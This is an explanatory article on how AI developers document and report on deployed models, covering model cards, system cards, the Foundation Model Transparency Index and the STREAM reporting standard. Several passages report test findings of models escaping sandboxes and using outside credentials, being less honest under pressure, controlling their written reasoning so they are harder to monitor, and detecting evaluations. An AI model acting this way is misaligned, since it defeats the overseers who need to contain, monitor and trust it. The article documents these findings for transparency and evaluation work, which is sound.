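# Shared norms for deploying and documenting capable AI models

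## What are shared norms for AI models, and who first called for them?

Shared norms for AI models are the practices that organisations building these models expect of one another when they release one, such as running particular tests beforehand, reporting on the results and forbidding certain uses. Some are only habits. Companies have written others into joint statements and pledges, and legislators have recently turned a few into law. These norms matter because outsiders see very little of what goes on inside an AI company, and most of what they know about a new model is what the company chose to publish.

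The models in question are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### From training to release

The developer (the organisation that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it) starts with an enormous collection of text. The model predicts the text piece by piece, and after each prediction the training procedure slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the next one. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, the developer refines the model by giving it examples to imitate and rewarding desirable answers. Finally, the developer builds a product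 around the model, with a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests. ChatGPT is such a product, or system, and GPT-5 is one of the models inside it.

Deployment means making a model available to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. Usually the model's parameters, or weights, stay on the developer's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for abuse and change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Developers also keep updating deployed systems by training them further or connecting them to new information, so a test result from launch day may not describe the system in use six months later.

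The developer chooses a model's data and training goal but doesn't specify its abilities, which follow from those choices in ways that nobody can fully work out in advance. Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a model's success at predicting text correlates with its average usefulness across many tasks but does little to predict when a particular skill will appear. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Lynch (2021) recounts in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* that GPT-3 could translate English into French after seeing few or no examples, an ability mostly absent from GPT-2.

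Six years later the surprises had become more serious. Anthropic did not train its Claude Mythos Preview model on security tasks, yet the model was so good at them that the company released it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes.

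So the developer has to test the model. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and other settings that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. A tester who gives a model no tools and one attempt may conclude that it cannot do a task that it does easily with a code editor and an hour to work.

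### Who depends on the results

A model report is any public document on a released model's properties and tests. Its main forms are the model card and the system card. A model card is a structured summary of the model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also covers safeguards, safety tests and the decision to release. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, if a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security and monitoring before going further.

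Different readers need different things from these documents. A company building a customer-service chatbot on somebody else's model wants to know where the model fails. Researchers want enough detail to repeat or dispute a test. Regulators have to judge whether a developer took a danger seriously, often without having run any tests themselves. The public mostly learns about model reports through journalists but bears many of the consequences if a report is wrong.

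None of them can easily do without the developer's account. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost no one can replicate one independently. The developer also knows things that no outside test would reveal, such as what went into the training data and which safety problems came up during development. Results from the developer are called first-party, and results from anyone independent of it are called third-party. For many questions, only first-party results exist.

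A list of benchmark scores is also no substitute for a fuller account. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions, so a customer comparing scores would have missed the problem.

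### Norm, best practice, standard, law

People use these four words almost interchangeably in debates about AI, which causes a lot of confusion. Publishing a safety report at launch is a useful example for telling them apart, because it has been, or could be, all four.

Publishing pre-deployment test results in a model card or system card is a norm to the extent that developers expect it of one another. Bengio and colleagues call this common practice. Where it is just a norm, a developer that doesn't publish its results faces only complaints and some loss of reputation.

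A best practice is a way of working that informed people recommend as the best now known. Experts might recommend that developers publish a model's report before releasing the model and include tests by outsiders. If the experts were right but hardly any developer complied, the field would have a best practice but no norm. A whole industry can also settle into a mediocre habit, which would be a norm without being a best practice.

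A standard is a written specification precise enough for an outsider to check whether a developer has followed it. A standard for safety reports would have to specify the tests and the report's format, and either fix the elicitation settings or require the developer to state them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes some documentation mandatory. The law, which came into force on 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a "transparency report" before or when they deploy a new one. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing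 the same information satisfies the requirement, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers that do not comply.

The Act also shows that a law can be passed before a standard exists. Anyone can check whether a developer listed its model's languages, but it is harder to judge whether the developer ran adequate safety tests, because the Act leaves the assessments to each large developer's own safety framework. The legislators seem to have been aware of this gap. They found that publishing safety frameworks was already an "industry best practice" but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. They required large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". They listed these three separately and did not say what the industry's consensus is.

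### The call for norms

Arguments about what AI developers owe one another when releasing models go back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released a smaller text generator, reasoning that models of that size were already public. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated the withheld model but decided against publishing it as planned, to help establish norms for responsible release. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, concluded that the field needed to agree on what to publish. These norms concerned publication, and the worry was mainly about releasing a model's weights or code at all.

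The call for shared norms most directly relevant to deployed models came from a meeting about GPT-3 on 14 October 2020, attended by researchers from OpenAI, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other universities. GPT-3 was then the largest publicly disclosed language model of its type. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. Participants suggested that the leading developers might have only a "six- to nine-month advantage" over everyone else, and widely agreed that these developers should use their position to set norms for the field. Lynch, writing for Stanford with contributions from two of the paper's four authors, referred only to a "short window of opportunity" before others built similar or better models.

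The figure of six to nine months is an estimate, not a measurement, and its sources are unnamed because the meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The argument does not depend on the exact figure. While two or three organisations have the most capable models, only they need to agree on a norm, and later arrivals may copy it. Once a dozen have such models, one company that ignores the norm can undo much of the effect of the others' restraint.

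One objection is that a company with a lead of a few months has a strong commercial reason to use that time to sell its product. Another is that norms written by the leaders may favor them. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the paper, worked at OpenAI. Participants did suggest ideas that would have shifted some of the work to others, including more resources for universities to build and evaluate models, a legal duty to disclose AI-generated media, and better tools for measuring harm.

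In August 2021 a large group of Stanford researchers also proposed that it was time to establish professional norms, Synced (2021) reported. Their proposal appeared in a long study of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can serve many purposes. By May 2022 the window had been closed for about a year, by the participants' own estimate. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) described how developers' approaches to release differed. Meta and the research collective EleutherAI favoured broadly open release. OpenAI let the public use its models only through an online interface, and Microsoft opened its own interface to a restricted set of academics. Google and DeepMind had released only papers for their largest models.

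### The 2022 joint statement

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI, and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold access to language models, published the *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment* (2022), which they called a preliminary set of best practices. The trade publication Slator, in *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022), placed it directly after the Stanford call, as though one had led to the other. The recommendation does not mention the 2020 meeting, but OpenAI was involved in both.

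Under "Prohibit misuse", one of the recommendation's three headings, the companies asked providers to publish usage guidelines that forbid material harm, such as spam, fraud and disguised political campaigning. The guidelines should also rule out unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. The companies asked providers to enforce these guidelines and suggested limiting the rate of requests, filtering content, approving applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity.

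Under "Mitigate unintentional harm," the companies recommended comprehensively evaluating a model's limitations, working to reduce bias in the training data, and using techniques such as learning from human feedback. Because prevention cannot always remove every unintended harm, they also asked providers to document known weaknesses and vulnerabilities, such as bias or the ability to produce insecure code. They said the documentation should include safety advice specific to the model and its use. This part of the statement is the closest to a modern system card.

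The last heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", covers three loosely related recommendations. Providers should build teams with diverse backgrounds, publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat the workers in their supply chain with respect, for example by letting people who label model outputs opt out of a given task.

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), the web page that carried the statement, also included messages of support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a policy research group in Washington), and Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Google called the statement "a thoughtful step" and Microsoft welcomed it, but none of the supporters promised to follow it.

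It would also have been hard to tell whether they had. The statement contains no measurable requirements, reporting format or means of checking compliance. An outsider can see whether a company has published usage guidelines, but can't verify the rest. There is no minimum number of tests for a comprehensive evaluation, and a single paragraph on bias and a 200-page system card would both count as documentation. Because only "known" weaknesses have to be documented, a developer that tests very little will have very few to document. By the definitions above, the three companies had written down best practices rather than a standard, hoping that others would adopt them and so make them norms.

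They were open about these limits. They expected the recommendations to "change significantly over time", based them on their own experience of serving models through an online interface, and invited others to join in. If they had specified particular tests in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT existed, the list would probably have been obsolete within a year or two. It is harder to see why they left out a reporting format, which would have stayed useful for longer.

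Only Liang's message expressed a real reservation. Liang praised the companies for taking a first step, but said that academia, industry and civil society all needed a larger part in working out the details, and that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result. This echoed the May proposal, in which Liang and colleagues had argued that how the community should decide was a more important question than what a good release policy was. They proposed a review board. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share, and a researcher would apply with a proposal of two or three pages. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess the proposal, and the board would make a recommendation. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone would see when it departed from the board's advice. Norms would develop case by case, much as they do in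 courts.

The proposal covered only access for researchers, not commercial deployment, and it depended on developers volunteering for scrutiny. But it raised a problem that the joint statement did not address: a board dominated by developers would not win public trust, and one that excluded them might get nothing done. Nobody had solved this problem by February 2023, when *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) observed that discussions of safe release still had "no standards body or default convener". Industry has since founded its own body, the Frontier Model Forum, and governments have also become involved.

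The three companies left three main questions open in 2022. What should a developer document, and in how much detail, so that an outsider can understand a deployed model? Why have organisations not agreed on common safety practices when nearly all of them say they want them? And how did people in medicine, biology, nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and software security agree on theirs, when they also had rivals to worry about and secrets to keep?

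## What do model cards and system cards tell the public?

In 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs could have used a reporting format that had existed for three years. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page record called a model card. They had in mind models that do one job. The proposed card has nine headings, which are easy to follow in one of the paper's worked examples, a program that judges whether the person in a photograph is smiling.

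### The nine fields of a model card

Under "model details", the developer gives its name, the model's version, date, type and licence, and an address for questions. "Intended use" covers the uses and users the developer had in mind and the uses it advises against. For example, a smile detector built to sort holiday photos might be unsuitable for judging job applicants. "Factors" are things that could affect how well the model works, such as the person's age or skin type, the camera and the lighting. "Metrics" covers the measures of error the developer chose, its reasons for choosing them, and the threshold at which the model classifies a face as smiling.

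Under "evaluation data", the developer identifies the pictures it used for testing and explains why it chose them. The developer should do the same for "training data", though Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers often can't share it. They then wanted at least a description of which groups appear in the data and how often. "Quantitative analyses" gives the results, first for each factor alone and then for combinations of factors, since a detector can do well on women and on older people but badly on older women. "Ethical considerations" covers sensitive data, possible harms and whatever the developer did about them. "Caveats and recommendations" covers everything else, such as a group of people missing from the test.

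The main innovation was reporting results by group. A single accuracy figure can hide a model's failures for some people, and those failures are harder to miss when a card shows results for each group.

Language models fit the model card format badly. They have thousands of uses, many of which the developer never thought of, so nobody can list all the relevant factors. Their behaviour also depends on the filters, tools and instructions the developer adds. OpenAI therefore published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing dangerous things that testers had got early versions to do and what the company had changed before launch. Unlike the 2019 model card, this kind of document is meant to justify a release. Samadi proposes a good test for it in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*: an outside reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety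 claim, to the safeguards, and to the risk that remains.

### Inside one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, shows how far the format has grown. The two names belong to one model. Fable, the public version, has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has looser filters for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The card's contents list runs to page 210. After a summary of four pages, the main parts divide the space like this:

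| Part of the card | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, paid data workers, usage policy, outside testing |
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risks from a misaligned model |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, strength of the filters |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
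| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an autonomous agent, resistance to hidden instructions |
| Alignment | 49 | Misleading users, evading oversight, reliability of the assessment itself |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Benchmarks in coding, mathematics, science and office work |

Training data had its own heading in the two-page card of 2019 and takes up less than a page here. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated, then uses most of the paragraph to describe how its web crawler behaves.

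It is easiest to see how test results lead to release decisions in the case of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new type.

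Anthropic asked specialists to seek help from a version of the model without the usual refusals and to rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists judged the model about equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just over the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. In another exercise, biologists paired with language-model specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists.

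Anthropic concluded that Fable may have CB-1 capabilities and treated it as though it did. It decided that the model falls short of CB-2 because it rarely comes up with new ideas, has poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. So the company released Fable to everyone, with real-time filters, a reward scheme for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. It also restricted some legitimate but risky biology research, as it had for the previous model.

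An outsider can compare the CB-1 decision with the numbers. The CB-2 decision is a judgement call, and the crop-disease exercise is arguably evidence against it, since the generalists made up most of their disadvantage. The card for the next version, 5.2, published in November, has the same problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the newer model was below CB-2 but asked what score would have put it above.

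The September card does include findings that are unflattering to Anthropic. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in the test's sealed-off environment, or sandbox, and read files outside it. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor.

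Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covered the same risk areas in the same order and compared the results with those for Mythos 5.1. Readers can therefore track one company's models over time fairly well, but comparing models from different companies is harder.

### How OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on a website for safety documents. It also published a short version, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, with several of the same findings. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and that the company now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. The full card discusses how far the alignment tests can be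 trusted, given that a model may realise it is being tested.

Two rival developers told the public in the same month that their newest models might be harder to monitor. These disclosures are useful, but each developer used its own tests, so readers can't tell from the two cards which model is harder to monitor.

Google spreads the same kind of information over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews", and they are much closer to the 2019 idea than to Anthropic's volumes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from early 2026, has dealt with architecture and training data by the end of its second page, because it refers readers to the older Gemini 3 Pro card for both. The company puts full results on dangerous capabilities in separate safety reports and summarises them in the model cards, according to Google DeepMind's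 *Frontier safety* page. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for instance, explains the scenarios behind its cyber tests, such as whether the model would make a major attack cheaper to carry out. (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework.)

This arrangement lets a customer check what a model accepts as input without searching through a chapter on virology. But a reader who wants full information about Gemini 3.1 Pro needs at least two cards and a safety report, and has to work out which of the older statements still apply.

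That last difficulty came up in 2025, when critics called Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro too thin. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, objected that versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the base model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. A norm of reporting on frontier models also leaves each developer to decide which of its models are at the frontier. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

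The content also varies between companies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card had the most detailed reporting on the system. Meta gave space to Llama 4's environmental footprint, while xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack.

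### What the developer intended

Model cards and system cards mainly describe what a developer measured. A model specification, or model spec, describes how the developer wants the model to behave, such as which instructions take priority or when it should refuse. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

A reader needs both the system card and the developer's spec to tell whether a behavior is a fault or a policy. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 more often went along with a business customer's instruction to assert something false if the falsehood seemed harmless. If the developer wants the model to be honest in such cases, the training has partly failed. If the developer accepts harmless falsehoods, the training worked, and the public can argue with the policy. The test result is the same in both cases, and a spec alone is no evidence of how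 the model behaves.

Specs are newer than model cards and have had less outside scrutiny. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world have begun to publish specs but that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. Their paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 9 November 2026, classifies the kinds of spec a developer might write and gives advice on drafting and implementing them. It also lists eight open problems in writing specs for safe and desirable behaviour. Best practices are not yet well established, and it is too early to know whether developers will follow the paper's advice.

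### Keeping score

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. Percy Liang, who questioned the legitimacy of company-written norms in 2022, is a co-author.

The team draws up 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. A company gets a point for each indicator it satisfies. The indicators cover a model's raw materials (data, labour and computing power), its properties and release, and its use and effects on society. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern the raw materials, and 12 of those are about how the company acquired its data. One indicator, for example, requires a company to disclose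 its top five sources for a given method of acquisition. The team gathers the information, assigns scores and gives each company a chance to respond before publication.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
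| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the team collected information on six |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition. The top group also included Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller firms that, like IBM, sell mainly to businesses, and the three averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral ranked below them, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

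Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, how people use the finished model and how it affects the economy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Companies were more open about testing and usually published evaluations of abilities and risks, although often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

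A company can publish very long system cards and still get a middling score, because a third of the points are for information about what went into the model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, for example, has less than a page on its training data.

Much of the drop in the average score from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the measurement, though Wan and colleagues describe it as a reversal of earlier progress. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

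The information also came from different sources in the two years. In 2024 companies could score points by telling the team things they had never published, and they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 only 30% of the companies that the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The team scored six companies, including Anthropic, without a report, using what it could find itself with some help from an AI agent. A company that stops cooperating will probably lose points even if its public documents don't change.

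Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Refusing to take part also reduces openness. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer, drops small enough that the new indicators could account for them.

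Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five companies in the Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. That is a guess from five cases, but it fits with the companies at the top, which sell to businesses. Unlike most chatbot users, business customers ask suppliers awkward questions before they sign a contract.

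### Cards for open-weight models

The Index covers a handful of well-known companies. Thousands of other developers release open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, where the model card is a text file stored with the weights. Developers there have widely adopted the 2019 proposal, at least in form. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026 and found that 498 had a card.

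About three quarters of the cards (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Safety sections often gave only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without saying how it had been tested or what had gone wrong. Developers rarely explained whether they had trained their model on another model's outputs, so users could not tell where its refusal behavior came from.

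The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered, and the identity of the developer was a much better predictor. Chae and colleagues measured coverage by counting safety-related keywords, which is crude because a card can mention cybersecurity without containing anything useful about it. But that flaw would tend to make the cards look better than they are. These omissions matter more for open-weight models because the developer can't recall a downloaded copy.

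Mamirov and colleagues reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how far anyone can explain the model's workings. Mitchell and colleagues' headings remain a general idea of what belongs in a card, but section names vary so much that it would be hard to write a program to compare the same field across 100 cards.

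The same researchers built a scorecard for 50 models, including the leading commercial ones. xAI came out near the top with about 80%, although it tied for last in the Transparency Index with 14 out of 100.

Both numbers can be right. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, the subjects that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on, and only 15% to data. They also used a different method, in which three language models voted on whether search results contained the information, at a total cost of under $3 for 50 models. The Index team spent a year on 13 companies and checked every item by hand. The Index deserves more trust as a measurement, but a reader who only wants to know whether a developer tested for dangerous abilities will learn more from the category scores than from the total, because a low total may mostly reflect secrecy about data.

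### Who reads 210 pages?

One objection to these scores is that they reward disclosure, and a longer report does not necessarily leave anyone better informed. Very few customers, journalists or legislators will read 210 pages of test results, especially when another card arrives three weeks later. Even enthusiasts skip parts of these cards. A review of Anthropic's June 2026 card on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, glosses over whatever had changed little since the previous cards. In a long report, a serious admission can also get lost among dozens of reassuring charts.

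Long documents also contain more mistakes. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labeled Mythos instead of Fable. The two versions differ only in their safeguards, so the error matters to anyone trying to find out what the public version will do.

Most people don't need to read a whole card because they rely on someone else to do it. Another LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, summarizes what was new in the September card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announces a comparison of the June card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable they are. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gave security professionals the figure they would probably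 care about most. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Journalists can report such a figure only if the developer has published it.

Detail also lets readers disagree with the developer. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for models that double the pace of the company's own AI research. The card reported an estimated acceleration of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz pointed out that those figures don't rule out a doubling, and that 32 of the 100 refits of the estimate were two or higher. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold after all, because of the progress it expected from future models. A two-page card would probably have left out the evidence against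 Anthropic's original judgment.

This defence only works for detail that bears on a decision. Forty pages of benchmark scores do little to explain why the company thought the model was safe to release. An interval of 1.62 to 2.28 was informative only because Anthropic had said in advance that the limit was two. Anthropic gave no comparable number for the biological threshold, and more pages of expert ratings would not have made up for that.

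Developers can publish both a long report and a short one. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that every developer of a high-impact model fill in the same 20 to 30 core fields, including intended use, main benchmarks, broad types of training data and known risks, and publish them in a machine-readable form. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already write summaries, so agreeing on the same fields would take them very little work.

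## What must a developer report for a test score to mean something?

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. An older model, o1, had also scored 59%. From those scores alone, an outsider can't tell whether 59% is high or low, whether the testers got the model's best performance, how much of the result was luck, or what score would have worried OpenAI. A shared template with a space for "main benchmarks" would leave out this information.

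*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting results from benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories, which run from the danger a test is about to the decision a developer bases on the result. Each criterion has a minimum level worth half a point and a fuller level worth one point, with sample wording for developers to adapt. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to tests of hacking or automated AI research.

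STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it completely and get full marks. But anyone who read the description could see that the test was poor.

### What the test is for

STREAM's first category, threat relevance, requires the developer to connect each test to a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and which of the AI model's abilities would help them. Suppose the developer is worried about novices who can read scientific papers but have never worked in a laboratory. People usually learn troubleshooting by practice, so a model that scores well on a troubleshooting test might supply what these novices lack. The same score would matter much less if the developer were worried about a government laboratory staffed by virologists.

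The developer also has to state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has the dangerous ability, or lacks it. McCaslin and colleagues invent a multiple-choice troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert help, since the questions are much easier than rescuing a real experiment. For the same reason, a score above 60% proves little, and the developer has to test further. A reader who doesn't know this could easily mistake a high score for proof of danger.

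The third requirement is a sample question with its answer, and a note on whether the question is typical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives a case where this would have helped. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers learned the general subject but not whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, and they couldn't look up the questions as they could have with a public benchmark.

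### How answers become a score

OpenAI had used a version of the virology test in which each question has a single right answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio ran both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

So the first pair of scores suggested that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor, and the second pair suggested that it was. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have reached its ceiling, so that a more capable model could no longer score higher. (OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole drop from 59% to 44%.)

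OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But few readers would have guessed how much the score depended on the format. OpenAI did better with another test, ProtocolQA, where it clearly explained that it had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

Test construction and grading is STREAM's largest category, with nine criteria. The developer has to report the number of questions, the answer format, any departure from the test designer's method, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If the answers are free text, the developer also has to describe the grading. Human graders should have relevant qualifications, and the report should state whether they knew which answers came from a model and how often they agreed with one another. An automated grader is usually another language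 model. The developer has to name it, because such graders sometimes recognise answers from models in their own family and mark them more generously. The developer also has to state whether it checked the automated grades against experts' grades.

### How hard the testers tried

Testers can change a score substantially without changing the questions, which is why STREAM has a category for elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a single model, which scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra software to organise its work. It scores 63.7% when testers also give it more computing time and keep the best of five attempts. A developer could truthfully publish only the first figure, even though a determined user might get results closer to the last one.

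A model with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it knows the answers, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. STREAM requires the developer to report which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get past them, and whether they tested the released version or an earlier one. Testing a version without safeguards doesn't fully solve the problem, because the training that removes refusals can also make a model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in an earlier OpenAI report where the version with safeguards scored higher.

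Testers can also tune their prompts and settings too closely to a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union. It warns testers not to refine their set-up on the questions that produce the final score, because it may then suit only those questions. The network suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% of the test for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

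This advice works badly for small tests. On a 33-question test, 20–30% is seven to ten questions, and a score on ten questions is mostly noise. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. But a developer with a small private test still can't have both careful tuning and a precise score, so readers need to know which one the developer gave up.

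Some settings on the network's list are easy to overlook. For example, testers should record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model's abilities can differ materially between providers. They should also report any sign that the model detected it was being tested, and check whether it cheated, perhaps by finding the answers online.

### How much of the score is luck?

Suppose a model scores 70% on the 33-question test. (The figure is hypothetical.) Nobody cares much about those exact 33 questions. They stand in for all the similar ones that the designers could have written, and another 33 would probably have given a different score. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, which extends on either side of the score by a margin of roughly

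margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. For this test the calculation is

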